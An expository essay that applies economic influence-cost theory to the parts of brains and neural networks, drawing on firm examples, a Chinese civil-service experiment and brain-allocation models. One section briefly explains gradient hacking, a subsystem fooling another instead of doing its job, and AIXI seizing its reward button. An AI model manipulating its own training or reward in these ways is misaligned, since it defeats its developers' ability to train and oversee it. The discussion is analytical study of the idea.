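# Influence activities and internal lobbying among the parts of a learned mind

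## Influence costs in firms and what they would require of a mind

In the economics of organizations, an influence activity is one part of an organization's use of time or other resources to sway a central decision in its own favour. Examples include a department head spending a week padding a budget request and an employee collecting certificates in the hope of a promotion. Influence costs are the resulting losses to the whole organization. They include the resources spent on lobbying, the bad decisions it causes, and the drawbacks of the rules that managers adopt to prevent it. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the idea in the late 1980s, while trying to explain why firms do not grow without limit.

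A similar question arises about minds. A brain has many systems that can push behaviour in different directions, and so does an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In both, something has to determine which part prevails, and some researchers describe the result in political terms, as a coalition of sub-parts. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that people staff a firm's divisions and bring their own interests, such as their careers and finances, whereas the parts of a mind developed together. In a neural network, they usually did so under a single measure of the whole system's performance. The economic theory assumes more than the word "lobbying" suggests, and whether anything like lobbying could arise in a mind depends on those assumptions.

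### Why an honest manager still pays

Ronald Coase, who founded this branch of economics in 1937, asked why one enormous firm does not do everything if a firm can do some things more cheaply than a market can. Oliver Williamson later made the question harder by pointing out that a big firm could buy a small one, leave it alone, and intervene only where that would do some good. If this policy of "selective intervention" were possible, the merged firm would never do worse than the two separate ones.

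Milgrom and Roberts deny that intervention can be limited to cases where it helps. Their chapter in Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990) starts from the point that authority to intervene when it helps is also authority to intervene when it does not. Some of the resulting damage comes from managers who meddle because managing is their job, favour a protégé or take bribes, and better managers would prevent it. Influence costs remain even when the person in charge is honest, competent and devoted to the firm.

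Influence costs remain because the centre (whatever decides among the parts; in a firm, the head office) depends on other people for information, and the people who know most about a decision are often those it will affect. The centre could ignore or punish all lobbying, and Milgrom and Roberts assume that organizations do so wherever they can. But the centre would want to announce such a policy in advance and would later want to break it.

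Their example is a promotion. A firm wants its people to work hard, so it promises the better job to the most productive worker. By the end of the year the work is already done, and the only open question is who would do the new job best. That may be a colleague with better training and credentials, and a manager who cares about the firm will promote the colleague. But everyone expected this, so some of them spent part of the year building up their credentials instead of working. The problem arises without anyone being corrupt or stupid, simply because the manager is willing to use good information once it arrives.

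A shrewd manager can discount what self-interested people report, but this does not eliminate influence costs. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, explains why. If the manager took every report at face value, each subordinate would gain a great deal by slanting the evidence. So in the stable outcome, subordinates slant their reports, and the manager expects exactly that amount of slant and subtracts it. The decision is unbiased, but the effort that went into slanting is still lost, even though nobody was fooled.

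Milgrom and Roberts sort the costs into three categories. The most direct is lost work. Employees withhold or distort information, avoid risky but profitable investments that would look bad if they failed, or waste time finding out what is on the agenda and how it might affect them. Powell cites IBM, which in 1984 took power away from its personal-computer division in Boca Raton. The division's head then regularly spent several days a week at headquarters in Armonk, New York, dealing with internal politics and approvals.

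Bad decisions are another kind of influence cost. The centre can sometimes correct for the slant in a report, but only if it knows what the writer wants and roughly what the writer knows. The US Congress, for example, relies on the military for information about military spending. Rivalry between the services, personal ambition and sincere worry about national security may all lie behind the same request, and Congress cannot separate them.

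The remaining category of influence costs is the harm done by policies that limit lobbying but would be foolish if influence were not a problem. Promotion by seniority sometimes puts the wrong person in a key job, but employees can't gain seniority by lobbying. A university that makes each school live on its own revenue stops schools from lobbying for shared funds, but also prevents some transfers that would have been worth making. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, had already suggested accepting such rigidity in decisions that matter a lot for who gets what and very little for the organization as a whole. This category is easy to overlook because an organization in which nobody lobbies may have no influence problem, or it may have rigid rules that prevent lobbying but do harm of their own. Anyone who looks for influence costs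 in a brain or a network faces the same ambiguity.

Milgrom and Roberts illustrate the theory with a takeover. Late in 1980 Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in America, bought Houston Oil and Minerals and planned to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year Tenneco had lost 34 percent of Houston's managers, 25 percent of its explorationists and 19 percent of its production people, and could no longer keep Houston as a distinct unit. Houston had been paying its key people large production bonuses, but a Tenneco executive explained that the company had to apply one standard of compensation to everyone. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that head office saw a chance to trim generous pay, or that employees in other divisions envied it and made the exception hard to maintain. The case is weak evidence for the theory, because nobody recorded the lobbying and executives may simply have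 misjudged what would happen when they cut pay, a mistake that wiser executives would have avoided.

### Two divisions and a budget of ten

In an invented example, two divisions, A and B, share a budget of 10 units. If neither lobbies, head office gives each 5. Either division can spend 1 unit on lobbying, which shifts 2 units of the budget its way. The table shows what each division has left after paying for any lobbying it does.

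| | B stays quiet | B lobbies |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays quiet** | A 5, B 5 | A 3, B 6 |
| **A lobbies** | A 6, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

A does better by lobbying whether B stays quiet (6 against 5) or lobbies (4 against 3). B faces the same choice, so both lobby. The two shifts cancel and the budget still splits 5 and 5, but the divisions end up with 8 units between them instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the size of the budget, a division gains by lobbying whenever the shift it produces is larger than its cost, here 2 against 1.

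All of the waste in this example is lost work, since the decision itself comes out right. Head office could save the 2 units with a rule: 5 each, whatever anybody says. Suppose, though, that in some years one division finds a project so good that moving 2 units to it would be worth an extra 3 to the firm, and that only the division knows about it. The rule then throws away 3 in each of those years. If they come along with probability *p*, the rule costs 3*p* on average and saves 2, so it is worth having only when *p* is below two-thirds. (This assumes that without the rule head office would spot the real project through the lobbying. If it would not, the rule looks better.)

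In a year when the project does turn up, whatever the divisions have spent on lobbying is already gone. Keeping to the rule then saves nothing and costs 3, so an honest head office will want to break it. Once the divisions realize this, the rule no longer deters them from lobbying.

### A field experiment in the Chinese civil service

For a long time the support for this came from anecdotes and case studies. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) report a randomized experiment they ran with two provincial governments in China. It covered 3,785 junior civil servants in 788 townships. These were college graduates on two-year contracts who worked as clerks, teachers or nurses, and most badly wanted the permanent post that a good evaluation could bring. Each had two bosses, a party leader and an administrative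 leader, and only one of them would give the evaluation that counted.

The researchers randomly picked which of each employee's two bosses would be the evaluator. They told two-thirds of the employees at the start who it was. The remaining third would learn only at the end, so for about nine months, as far as they knew, either boss was equally likely to decide their future. The researchers did not tell the bosses which of them was the evaluator.

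Because the choice was random, the two bosses should have rated an employee about equally on average. But among employees who knew which boss would evaluate them, the evaluator's score was 0.31 points higher than the other boss's on a seven-point scale, or about 0.24 of a standard deviation. Among employees who did not know, the gap was −0.10 with a standard error of 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero.

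Keeping the evaluator's identity secret also improved employees' work. De Janvry and colleagues measured this by asking coworkers, whose opinions carried no weight in the promotion and whom employees therefore had little reason to court. The ratings these coworkers gave rose by 0.22 points, roughly the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Monthly pay, which includes bonuses for things like attendance and overtime, rose by 2.3 percent. For nurses the increase was about 115 yuan, equal to the pay for nearly six extra night shifts a month, though the sample contained only 193 nurses and the estimate is imprecise.

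Most of the influence the researchers could document took respectable forms. Employees who knew who their evaluator was were more likely to say that their most important task came from him, and they improved most in the areas he cared about. The evidence of flattery and personal favours was only indirect. About 15 percent of all employees named their relationship with supervisors as the hardest part of the job, and the share was 3 percentage points lower when the evaluator was secret. An influence activity can therefore be real hard work, and its cost is whatever it displaces.

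An evaluator from the employee's home county gave her a score 0.19 points higher when she knew he was the evaluator, but this advantage disappeared when she did not know. He could see where she came from in either case, so the favouritism seems to have come from her efforts to influence him rather than from his sympathies.

About a quarter of the sample dropped out, mostly through transfers and resignations, but the rates were similar in both groups and the main results held after correcting for the loss. A more important limit is that the experiment provides good evidence of diverted effort but much weaker evidence about bad decisions, and almost none about the drawbacks of rules. Secrecy had no detectable effect on how many employees won permanent posts and little effect on which ones did.

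### What the theory needs

Five conditions do the work in the theory, and removing any of them weakens or destroys the prediction.

1. There is a centre with discretion. Something decides among the parts and could decide differently depending on what they do. A fixed 5–5 split gives nobody anything to lobby for.
2. The parts hold information that the centre lacks. If they did not, the centre could stop listening and lose nothing.
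3. The parts gain from the centre's decisions. Milgrom traces influence activities to employment contracts that fail to compensate workers for later decisions when changing jobs is costly. Workers who came out the same either way would have no reason to bother.
4. The parts are able to act on that gain. Some behaviour open to them must shift the decision by more than it costs. They may also need to know where the decision lies, since the Chinese employees stopped favouring their evaluator once they could not tell which boss he was.
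5. The centre is unable to commit itself in advance to ignoring what the parts do. Whether a mind's centre shares this weakness is a separate question from whether a manager has it.

The third condition can be taken for granted in a firm, where an employee wants the promotion, but it is the hardest to pin down in a mind. It is not clear that a bundle of connections in a network wants anything, or what it would mean for the bundle to benefit. A part has a motive if it represents its own advantage and pursues it. A part is merely selected if it spreads because of its effects, whether or not it pursues anything, as a weed does. Economists write about motives, but the arithmetic of the two divisions would be the same if each "division" were a mindless habit and some process kept whichever habits ended up with the larger share.

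*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tries to give "gain" an exact meaning for networks. It treats a network's possible subagents as probability distributions, uses tools from economics and game theory to combine them, and bases each subagent's utility on how such networks are trained. Its theorems show when a network can divide into subagents that all benefit from being combined, and when combining them must leave some subagent worse off. This gives the third condition a definite mathematical meaning that allows for real conflicts of interest. It does not address the fourth condition, because a subagent that loses from a combination may be unable to do anything about it.

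### How training shapes the parts

A neural network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. To train the network, a programmer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. For a language model learning to predict text, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

The usual algorithm is gradient descent. For each parameter, it calculates a slope, which is how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly and all the others stayed the same. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats the process, often many thousands of times.

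Suppose a toy network has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and outputs *a* + 2*b*. The correct output is 10, and the loss is the square of the error. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the output is 8 and the loss is 4. The slope of the loss is −4 for *a* and −8 for *b*, because a change in *b* moves the output twice as far as the same change in *a*. With a step size of 0.05, *a* rises by 0.2 to 2.2 and *b* rises by 0.4 to 3.4. The output is now 9 and the loss is 1. The algorithm calculated both slopes from the network's formula, without using any reports from the parameters.

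A component is any part of a learned system that one can single out, such as a circuit, a rule, a specialized subnetwork or, in a brain, the system that runs habits. Working out how much each component contributed to a good or bad result is the problem of credit assignment. In the toy network the slopes do this job, and for very small changes they do it exactly. (Brains learn by other means, and nobody has shown that a brain minimizes a single loss.)

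Credit assignment gets much harder in reinforcement learning, where a system acts first and receives a reward afterwards. Zhang (2026) surveys the problem for language models in *From Reasoning to Agentic*. On hard competition mathematics, the model DeepSeek-R1 writes an average of about 23,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, and the only feedback may be whether the final answer was right. A common method called GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Before any rescaling, every token in the right answer then gets a credit of +0.75, including the false starts, and every token in the wrong answers gets −0.25, including the sound steps.

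Credit assignment is even cruder on longer tasks. When a model works through dozens of turns, searching the web or running code, a wrong move on the third turn can lead to dozens of later correct moves receiving the same penalty as the mistake. Zhang counts 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 meant to improve credit assignment, which suggests how unsettled the problem is. The credit is assigned to tokens, which are the system's actions. Gradient descent then passes it back to the parameters that produced those actions, so a component inside the network receives its share indirectly.

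### Three things a component might influence

In a firm, one manager may set this year's budget, decide who keeps a job next year and approve bonuses. In a learned mind, separate mechanisms can handle these tasks, and a component that influences one mechanism might have no influence over the others.

Training updates are the nearest thing to hiring and firing, since they determine which components grow stronger and which fade. But gradient descent is very unlike a manager as a centre. It follows a fixed formula and relies on no testimony, so the conditions about discretion and private information look doubtful. It does depend on the network's behaviour, because the gradients are calculated from what the network computed on its training examples. A component that altered that behaviour would alter the gradients too. Researchers use the term "gradient hacking" for a learned system, or part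 of one, acting so that training updates it in a direction it favours.

A controller that acts at run time looks more like a manager. Some large language models contain one, a small router that picks which few "expert" subnetworks will process each token. Such a controller relies on signals from the network itself, which leaves at least some room for those signals to mislead it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the puzzles that arise for an agent with working parts, describes the designer's problem as getting each subsystem to do its job without rewarding it for merely persuading the rest of the agent that the job is done. In its example, one subsystem forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track its own success. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to fool the first than to succeed. *Embedded Agency* also grants that treating subsystems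 as separate agents with their own goals is not very realistic. The example shows what an influence activity inside a mind would look like, but it is not evidence that one has occurred.

The reward signal in a learned mind corresponds to the bonus in a firm. Reward-channel capture means that a component raises its own recorded worth by acting on the process that scores or rewards it instead of by doing better work. The best-known version involves a whole agent, AIXI, which is an idealized mathematical agent that learns from rewards. If its programmers rewarded it by pressing a button whenever they liked what it did, seizing the button would be a better way to collect reward than working out what they wanted.

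Where the learner's feedback comes from makes a large difference here. *Embedded Agency* describes 2017 work by Everitt and colleagues that compares two arrangements. In ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback on a situation comes from that same situation, so a corrupted situation can inflate its own score. In a "decoupled" arrangement, the feedback comes from a different situation, and the learner can reach correct values even when some of the feedback is corrupt. The Chinese experiment used a rough human equivalent, measuring performance by asking colleagues who had no say in the promotion.

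Influence over one of these mechanisms can also carry over to another. In a network with a router, an expert that the router doesn't pick for an example contributes nothing to the output, so the loss doesn't update it on that example. An expert that the router picks more often gets trained more often. Influence over the run-time controller can therefore give a component an advantage in training, even if it has no direct influence over the training process.

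## The view that parts of a mind have their own stakes and must be managed

The economists Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo have built formal models that treat the brain as a firm. In these models, some brain systems have information that the central system lacks, and the systems' goals differ. Brocas and Carrillo therefore assume from the start the hardest condition for influence costs, that the parts gain from the centre's decisions. They derive the rules a sensible centre would impose on such parts, then compare the results with how people behave.

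In this literature, a brain system "requests" resources by using up the ones it has and "gains" when it performs its task better, but nobody supposes that it schemes.

### A rule that ties spending to work

Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, begin with two systems and three sources of conflict between them. The systems differ in information, because only one knows how much the person would enjoy consuming something today, and in time horizon, because that system considers only the present while the other looks ahead. The third conflict is over incentive salience, a neuroscience term for the pull of a reward, which can be stronger than the pleasure the reward brings.

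Suppose the two systems differ in both information and time horizon, and a treat is worth 8 to the short-sighted system on good days and 3 on ordinary ones. The far-sighted system would like to allow the treat only on good days, but it cannot tell which those are, and the short-sighted system would signal a good day every time. If the treat must always come with an extra hour of work, which the short-sighted system values at −5, the treat is worth having only on good days. The short-sighted system's choice then reveals which kind of day it is.

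Brocas and Carrillo show that the uninformed system does best to impose a link of this kind between consumption and labour in every period. Their working paper of the same title, Brocas and Carrillo (2006), summarises the rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today". Declining impatience also follows from the model, whereas traditional models of saving include a discount rate as an assumption.

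When the conflicts are over information and salience, the best rule is a ceiling on consumption. In the 2006 version, this rule is "consume what you want, just don't abuse". The informed system's knowledge still guides choices below the ceiling, and the ceiling prevents the excess consumption that an overly strong pull would cause.

Brocas and Carrillo connect these rules to habits such as keeping track of expenses and treating each spending decision separately. But people also learn these habits from their parents and from books about budgeting, so they are weak evidence that one brain system is regulating another.

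### Three systems and one supply

The most detailed model of this kind concerns attention. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models a person doing three tasks at once. System 0 handles a simple motor task, such as lifting an object, while Systems 1 and 2 handle mental tasks, such as picturing a rotated shape or recognizing a word. A "central executive system" divides a fixed supply of processing resources, *k*, among the three systems.

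Each system *l* needs an amount *θₗ* to do its task perfectly and receives an amount *xₗ*. Its payoff is

Πₗ(xₗ; θₗ) = αₗ uₗ(xₗ − θₗ) if xₗ ≤ θₗ, and 0 if xₗ > θₗ.

The weight *αₗ* measures how important the task is. The function *uₗ* is zero when the system has exactly what it needs and negative when it has less, and each further unit of shortfall hurts at least as much as the one before. Anything above the need does no harm, because the system can discard it at no cost. The executive's problem is to

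maximize Π₀ + Π₁ + Π₂, subject to x₀ + x₁ + x₂ ≤ k, with no xₗ below zero.

The executive knows how much the motor task needs. In the model, this is at least *k*, so the motor system could use the entire supply, and any unit given to a mental task is one the motor system could have used. The executive does not know the values of *θ₁* and *θ₂*, which are independent of each other, but it knows how likely each value is.

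Alonso and colleagues work out a special case in which the loss on each task is its weight times the square of the shortfall, every level of mental need up to some maximum is equally likely, and the motor task needs exactly *k*. For example, all the weights could be 1, the supply 10 and the maximum mental need 15. On this occasion, the rotation task needs 6, the word task 9 and the motor task 10.

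An executive that knew all this would spread the shortage evenly and leave each system 5 short, which gives them 1, 4 and 5. Suppose instead that it has to ask the systems what they need, and believes their answers. If the word system claims 12 instead of 9, the same calculation raises its share from 4 to 6. The rotation system can do the same, and if both claim the maximum of 15, each gets 5 and the motor system gets nothing.

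### Why the best rule is a cap

A firm could make exaggeration expensive by charging a division for what it takes. The executive has no money, so it can only change what it allocates to each system. Discounting inflated claims would not stop the systems from making them, just as it does not stop divisions in a firm.

The way out is to let a system's own request count only up to a ceiling that the request cannot move. Alonso and colleagues look for rules under which an honest request is a system's best choice whatever the others do, so that no system needs beliefs about its rivals or even needs to register that they exist. They prove that the best such rule must have the form

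x₁ = min{θ₁, x̄₁(θ₂)} and x₂ = min{θ₂, x̄₂(θ₁)},

with the motor system receiving whatever is left. The ceiling on system 1, written x̄₁, depends only on what system 2 requests, and the ceiling on system 2 depends only on what system 1 requests.

With a ceiling of this kind, a system gains nothing by exaggerating its need. A system that needs less than its ceiling already gets everything it can use, and one that needs more gets the ceiling whatever it reports. Understating its need could only leave it with less.

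The executive still has good reason to adjust each system's ceiling in response to the other's request. The more system 2 takes, the less is left for the other systems, so giving a unit to system 1 takes away something more valuable elsewhere. System 1's ceiling therefore falls as system 2's request rises, but by less than one unit for each unit requested, because the motor system's share also falls. Once system 2 reaches its own ceiling, larger requests have no effect, and system 1's ceiling stops falling. System 1 can always get the amount set by this lowest ceiling.

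For the special case, the paper's formula for the ceiling on system *i* while the other system *j* is getting all it needs is

yᵢ(θⱼ) = αᵢθ̄ᵢ/(αᵢ + 2α₀) − [2α₀/(αᵢ + 2α₀)]θⱼ,

where *θ̄ᵢ* is the largest need system *i* could have. With weights of 1 and a maximum of 15, the ceiling is 5 minus two-thirds of the other system's need. The corresponding formula for the guaranteed amount gives 3. (The two agree: if the other system needs 3, the ceiling is 5 − 2 = 3.) Since 6 and 9 are both above the guarantee, each mental task gets 3 and the motor task gets 4.

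| | Rotation (needs 6) | Word (needs 9) | Motor (needs 10) | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive knows the needs** | 1 | 4 | 5 | 75 |
| **Executive believes claims of 15 and 15** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 117 |
| **Caps** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 81 |

The caps eliminate the exaggeration but leave a loss of 6 compared with full knowledge, because the rotation task gets more than it should and the word task less. In terms of influence costs, the rule prevents the lobbying but causes the remaining loss. Alonso and colleagues make a broader comparison, averaging over all possible needs in a case with equal weights. Their rule does about 20 percent worse than full knowledge, while giving priority to one system does about 60 percent worse.

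The argument depends partly on a small assumption that a system with nothing to gain or lose by exaggerating its needs will do what is best for the executive. If the rotation system needs 1.5 and requests 3, it gets 3, throws half away and is no better or worse off than if it had been honest, but the word system's ceiling drops from 4 to 3.

### Grab until satiated

Alonso and colleagues show that a much simpler process produces the same allocation as the optimal rule. The executive sends resources to all the systems at fixed rates, and each system uses what arrives until it has enough. When one stops, the executive redirects that system's flow. The simpler process matters because brain systems do not submit requests, and a rule that needed negotiations between brain regions would be of little biological interest.

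In the example the guaranteed amounts are 3, 3 and 4 out of 10. If one unit arrives per unit of time, the starting rates are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose the rotation task needs only 1.5 this time, while the word task still needs 9. The rotation system stops at time 5, having received 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The executive can now work out the word system's ceiling, which is 5 minus two-thirds of 1.5, or 4. The word system has also received 1.5, so its rate rises to 0.5 to supply the remaining 2.5 over the last 5 units of time. The motor system gets the other 0.5 per unit of time and finishes with 4.5.

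The systems don't need advance information about their own needs. Each only has to respond to whether another unit would help. The executive has the harder job because it must set different rates and change them at the right moment. The only information it gets about a capped system's need is that it exceeds the cap, so it doesn't end up with an exact figure that would give it a reason to reopen the decision.

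### What the model predicts

If the caps are right, people who do several things at once should perform simple mental tasks perfectly and hard ones badly. In the example, any task that needs 3 or less gets everything it needs. An executive with full knowledge would instead take a little from the easy tasks to help the hard ones, so every task would suffer.

The other main prediction is that the executive adjusts slowly when the demands of repeated tasks change. Suppose it must learn from experience how demanding each type of task usually is. After several rounds in which system 1 needed a lot, the executive expects high needs again and raises system 1's ceiling. If the hard work then shifts to system 2, the executive gives system 1 too much for a while. Alonso and colleagues call this task inertia, and they connect it to the well-known laboratory finding that people are slower and make more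 mistakes just after switching tasks. In that research, brain scans show leftover activity in the system that used to matter, and the effect fades after a few rounds. They also predict that people will finish an easy task faster if the same task was hard last time, because resources now arrive at a higher rate.

Inertia gives a system a new reason to exaggerate its needs, just as a department has reason to use up its budget if heavy spending this year means a larger budget next year. The model excludes this by assuming that the executive learns each system's true needs after every round from how well the task went. Without that assumption, a system whose payoff included future rounds could gain by consuming more than it needed.

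Alonso and colleagues also find that using a single system for both mental tasks is better when those tasks matter little compared with the motor task, and that using separate systems is better when they matter a great deal. A single system would have information about the needs of both tasks and would divide its share between them well, but it would use the whole share and leave nothing for the motor task.

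Alonso and colleagues support the set-up itself with studies of people doing two tasks at once. Parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region toward the front of the brain, are usually more active when people do two tasks together than when they do one alone or both in turn. The areas that serve the two tasks show less activity in total than when each task is done alone, and people respond more slowly and make more errors. Alonso and colleagues report one study in which prefrontal activity did not rise, and they acknowledge that activity in a region does not establish what the region does.

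These findings support a limited supply and some kind of coordination, but they do not show that the systems have separate interests. A poorly informed executive would be enough to produce even inertia, which Alonso and colleagues count in favour of rival systems. If every system served the whole but had too few connections to signal its current need, the executive would still have to rely on past needs and so would adjust late after a switch.

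### What happened to the glucose evidence

The paper also relied on popular research on willpower. Psychologists had reported that exerting self-control makes people worse at later demanding tasks, an effect called ego depletion, and attributed it to a shortage of glucose, the sugar that fuels the brain. In one experiment, people who drank lemonade with glucose did better than those who drank it with a substitute. Alonso and colleagues thought this fit their prediction that a larger supply helps every system, and they suggested self-control as a good area for testing the theory.

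Later analyses have cast doubt on the glucose findings. All nine studies in the original 2007 paper supported the hypothesis. The review *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* reports an analysis showing that this was more successes than should have been expected, given the effect and sample sizes. Vadillo, Gold and Osman (2016), in *The Bitter Truth About Sugar and Willpower*, examined the distribution of the published p-values. Such values cluster near zero when an effect is real and tend to bunch just under the usual threshold of 0.05 when researchers have reported selectively. They concluded that publication or reporting bias may have inflated the effects in this literature.

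The proposed mechanism, glucose depletion, has problems too. *After a pair of self-control-intensive tasks, sucrose swishing improves subsequent working memory* cites findings that the usual self-control tasks do not consistently lower blood glucose. It also reports that just rinsing the mouth with sugar can improve performance, which is hard to explain as refuelling. In 2012 the psychology writer Christian Jarrett reported, in *Labs worldwide report converging evidence that undermines the low-sugar theory*, that new results pointed to motivation and the allocation of glucose rather than a lack of it. Replication Index's *The Power of Post-Hoc Power* (2025) declares the glucose theory dead and interprets a 2024 review by Roy Baumeister, the theory's best-known proponent, as effectively conceding the point.

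Ego depletion itself is less settled. According to *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards*, large experiments across many laboratories found no significant effect, while some other preregistered experiments found an effect, but a smaller one than expected. *An updated meta-analysis of the ego depletion effect* reports no significant effect in experiments that used more than one exhausting task, although two such tasks should leave people worse off than one if self-control used up a store.

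This doesn't refute the allocation model, because its mathematics doesn't require the scarce resource to be glucose, and the evidence that people perform worse when they do two things at once comes from other experiments. But the model has lost its most concrete example of a resource that an experimenter could measure, top up and watch the systems compete for.

### Why evolution might build parts that disagree

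Natural selection acts on whole animals, so an animal whose brain systems worked against each other would seem to be at a disadvantage. Biologists and economists have offered two mathematical answers to this objection.

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analyse decision-making structures designed for a single purpose. They find that when physiology limits what a brain can compute, the best possible structure can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another.

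A simple animal has to decide whether to approach some food. The ideal circuit would compute the best move from the animal's hunger, the size of the meal, the distance to the nearest predator and the available cover, but that may take more neurons than the animal can support. A smaller circuit has one unit that pushes toward food when the animal is hungry and another that pushes away when it smells a predator, and the stronger push wins. An observer watching only the food unit would see it push toward food even when the animal should run. Yet there may be no better design with so few neurons.

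So selection for one organism does not guarantee harmony among its parts. But such conflict is not necessarily wasteful. The food unit does the job for which selection kept it, and the animal is better off with the conflict than with any feasible design that lacked it. There is an influence cost only when a part's pushing makes the whole worse off than it could have been.

The other answer is about resistance to damage. In *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, Bisin and Iantchev (2010) compare two ways of connecting three modules. In the unitary design, all three modules connect to each other and produce one decision together. In the modular hierarchy, two advisory modules have no direct connection to each other. Each recommends an action, and a third module carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own reference action.

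As harmful mutations accumulate, every one affects behaviour in the unitary design, but many have no effect in the hierarchy, because a damaged adviser does no harm as long as the third module picks the other one. If each module has one mutation, all three affect behaviour in the unitary design and at most one does in the hierarchy. Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment a population with the hierarchy grows faster in the long run, even if the hierarchy saves no energy.

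The comparison is closer when the environment fluctuates. They assume that the unitary design detects smaller changes but uses more energy. The hierarchy then outperforms it only when precise enough.

Disagreement between modules also becomes useful when the environment fluctuates. In a numerical example where the environment never changes, 63 percent of the population end up with modules that favour different actions, but almost everyone still acts correctly, because only harmless mutations survive. When the environment flips every generation, 78 percent have such modules, and in any one generation between 45 and 90 percent of individuals choose an action wrong for their surroundings. The population still benefits from this variety, because individuals whose modules disagree need fewer mutations, if any, to suit the next environment. The exact percentages mean little, because Bisin and Iantchev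 chose the settings to keep the calculation manageable.

The advisers in this model do disagree, but they cannot lobby, because an adviser gains nothing when the third module follows its recommendation and has no way to make that more likely. Bisin and Iantchev support the claim that a well-adapted brain can contain parts that favour different actions, but not the much stronger claim that those parts compete to influence the centre.

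### Each system for itself

Only the allocation model, then, gives its systems something to lobby for, because each system's payoff depends only on its own task. Alonso and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that a neuron in the visual system responds to a few specific features and keeps firing as long as it detects them. A system made of such neurons, they argue, behaves as though only its own task mattered.

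But a cell that responds only to vertical lines is specialized, and specialization does not imply self-interest. A smoke detector responds only to smoke, yet it has no stake in how much battery power it gets. To show that a brain system has a stake of its own, an experimenter would have to find that it takes resources that would do more good elsewhere, and that this continues because it benefits that system. None of the dual-task studies looked for this.

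Alonso and colleagues also argue that cooperation would require more connections than a brain may be able to support. A cooperative system would have to report its needs to the executive, or else work out when its resources would be more valuable to another system and give them up. Grabbing resources until satiated requires very few connections. This is a good argument that brain systems follow simple rules, but a simple rule can look selfish without having been selected for the advantage it gives the system. In Alonso and colleagues' model, the executive also depends on the systems grabbing until satiated.

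The more recent paper *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* goes further and gives each brain region the objective of maximizing its influence over the others. The paper uses this objective to define efficient signalling, as a standard to compare with real brains, and does not show that brain regions seek influence. It notes that game theory is well established for players that lack agency.

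The allocation model also assumes that the executive can commit to its caps in advance, which managers cannot do. We therefore cannot use it to estimate how much lobbying goes on in a brain whose executive is less able to stick to its caps.

Alonso and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that evolution might have shaped each system's payoff to include the harm its consumption does to the others. They consider it an open question whether evolution would produce selfish, cooperative or partly cooperative systems. In the example with a supply of 10, a word system whose payoff included the motor system's losses would have no reason to claim 15.

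## The view that a shared loss leaves parts nothing to lobby for

If brain systems took one another's losses into account, they would have no reason to exaggerate their needs. Training a neural network seems to guarantee something similar, because it adjusts every parameter to reduce a single loss. On this view, a component gains nothing by influencing the centre's decisions in its own favour, so influence costs cannot arise.

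The case for this view combines an economic argument about organizations whose members all want the same thing with a machine-learning argument about what gradient descent does to a component that raises the loss.

### Organizations with no conflict of interest

In the theory of teams, Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Marschak (1955) began with this case in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* because it was a particularly simple form of organization. Economists often use "team" more broadly, for any organization, as *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) notes.

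The crew of a small boat is roughly a team. The lookout can see the rocks, the helmsman holds the tiller, and both want to get home. The lookout has every reason to report what he sees as accurately as he can, though the helmsman may mishear him or turn too late. Pratt and Zeckhauser make the general point in *Incentive-Based Decentralization* that members with fully shared interests cooperate automatically, within the limits and costs of passing information.

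Those limits can still make a team's problem hard. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) describes a theorem that Radner published in 1962. The theorem covers a class of teams in which no member's action affects what another observes, and the cost function is smooth and bowl-shaped. In these teams, a plan that no member could improve by changing only his own part is also the best plan for the team.

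Outside that class, a team can get stuck. Suppose two members must each choose method X or method Y. Together they earn 10 if both choose X, 6 if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. Once both have settled on Y, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so the team keeps earning 6.

Teams are even harder to analyse when one member's action changes what another observes. Gupta and colleagues cite an example by Hans Witsenhausen in which one member sees only a noisy version of the other's action. The formulas look simple, but the best strategy is nonlinear and very hard to find.

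A network can have the same difficulties without any lobbying. Its loss need not be bowl-shaped, so training can stop where no small change helps, even though a large change to several parts would. The two members lose 4 units by staying with Y because they coordinate poorly, though neither uses any resources to influence the other. Waste inside a network is therefore not enough to show that its parts compete.

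### The two divisions with one payoff

In the earlier example, two divisions shared a budget of 10, and either could spend 1 unit to shift 2 units its way. Both lobbied, because each kept whatever it got. Suppose head office now gives each division half of their combined total after lobbying.

| | B stays quiet | B lobbies |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays quiet** | A 5, B 5 | A 4.5, B 4.5 |
| **A lobbies** | A 4.5, B 4.5 | A 4, B 4 |

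Moving 2 units from one division to the other no longer benefits either of them. Lobbying uses up 1 unit, and the division that lobbies bears half of that loss. Each division therefore loses 0.5 by lobbying, whether or not the other lobbies.

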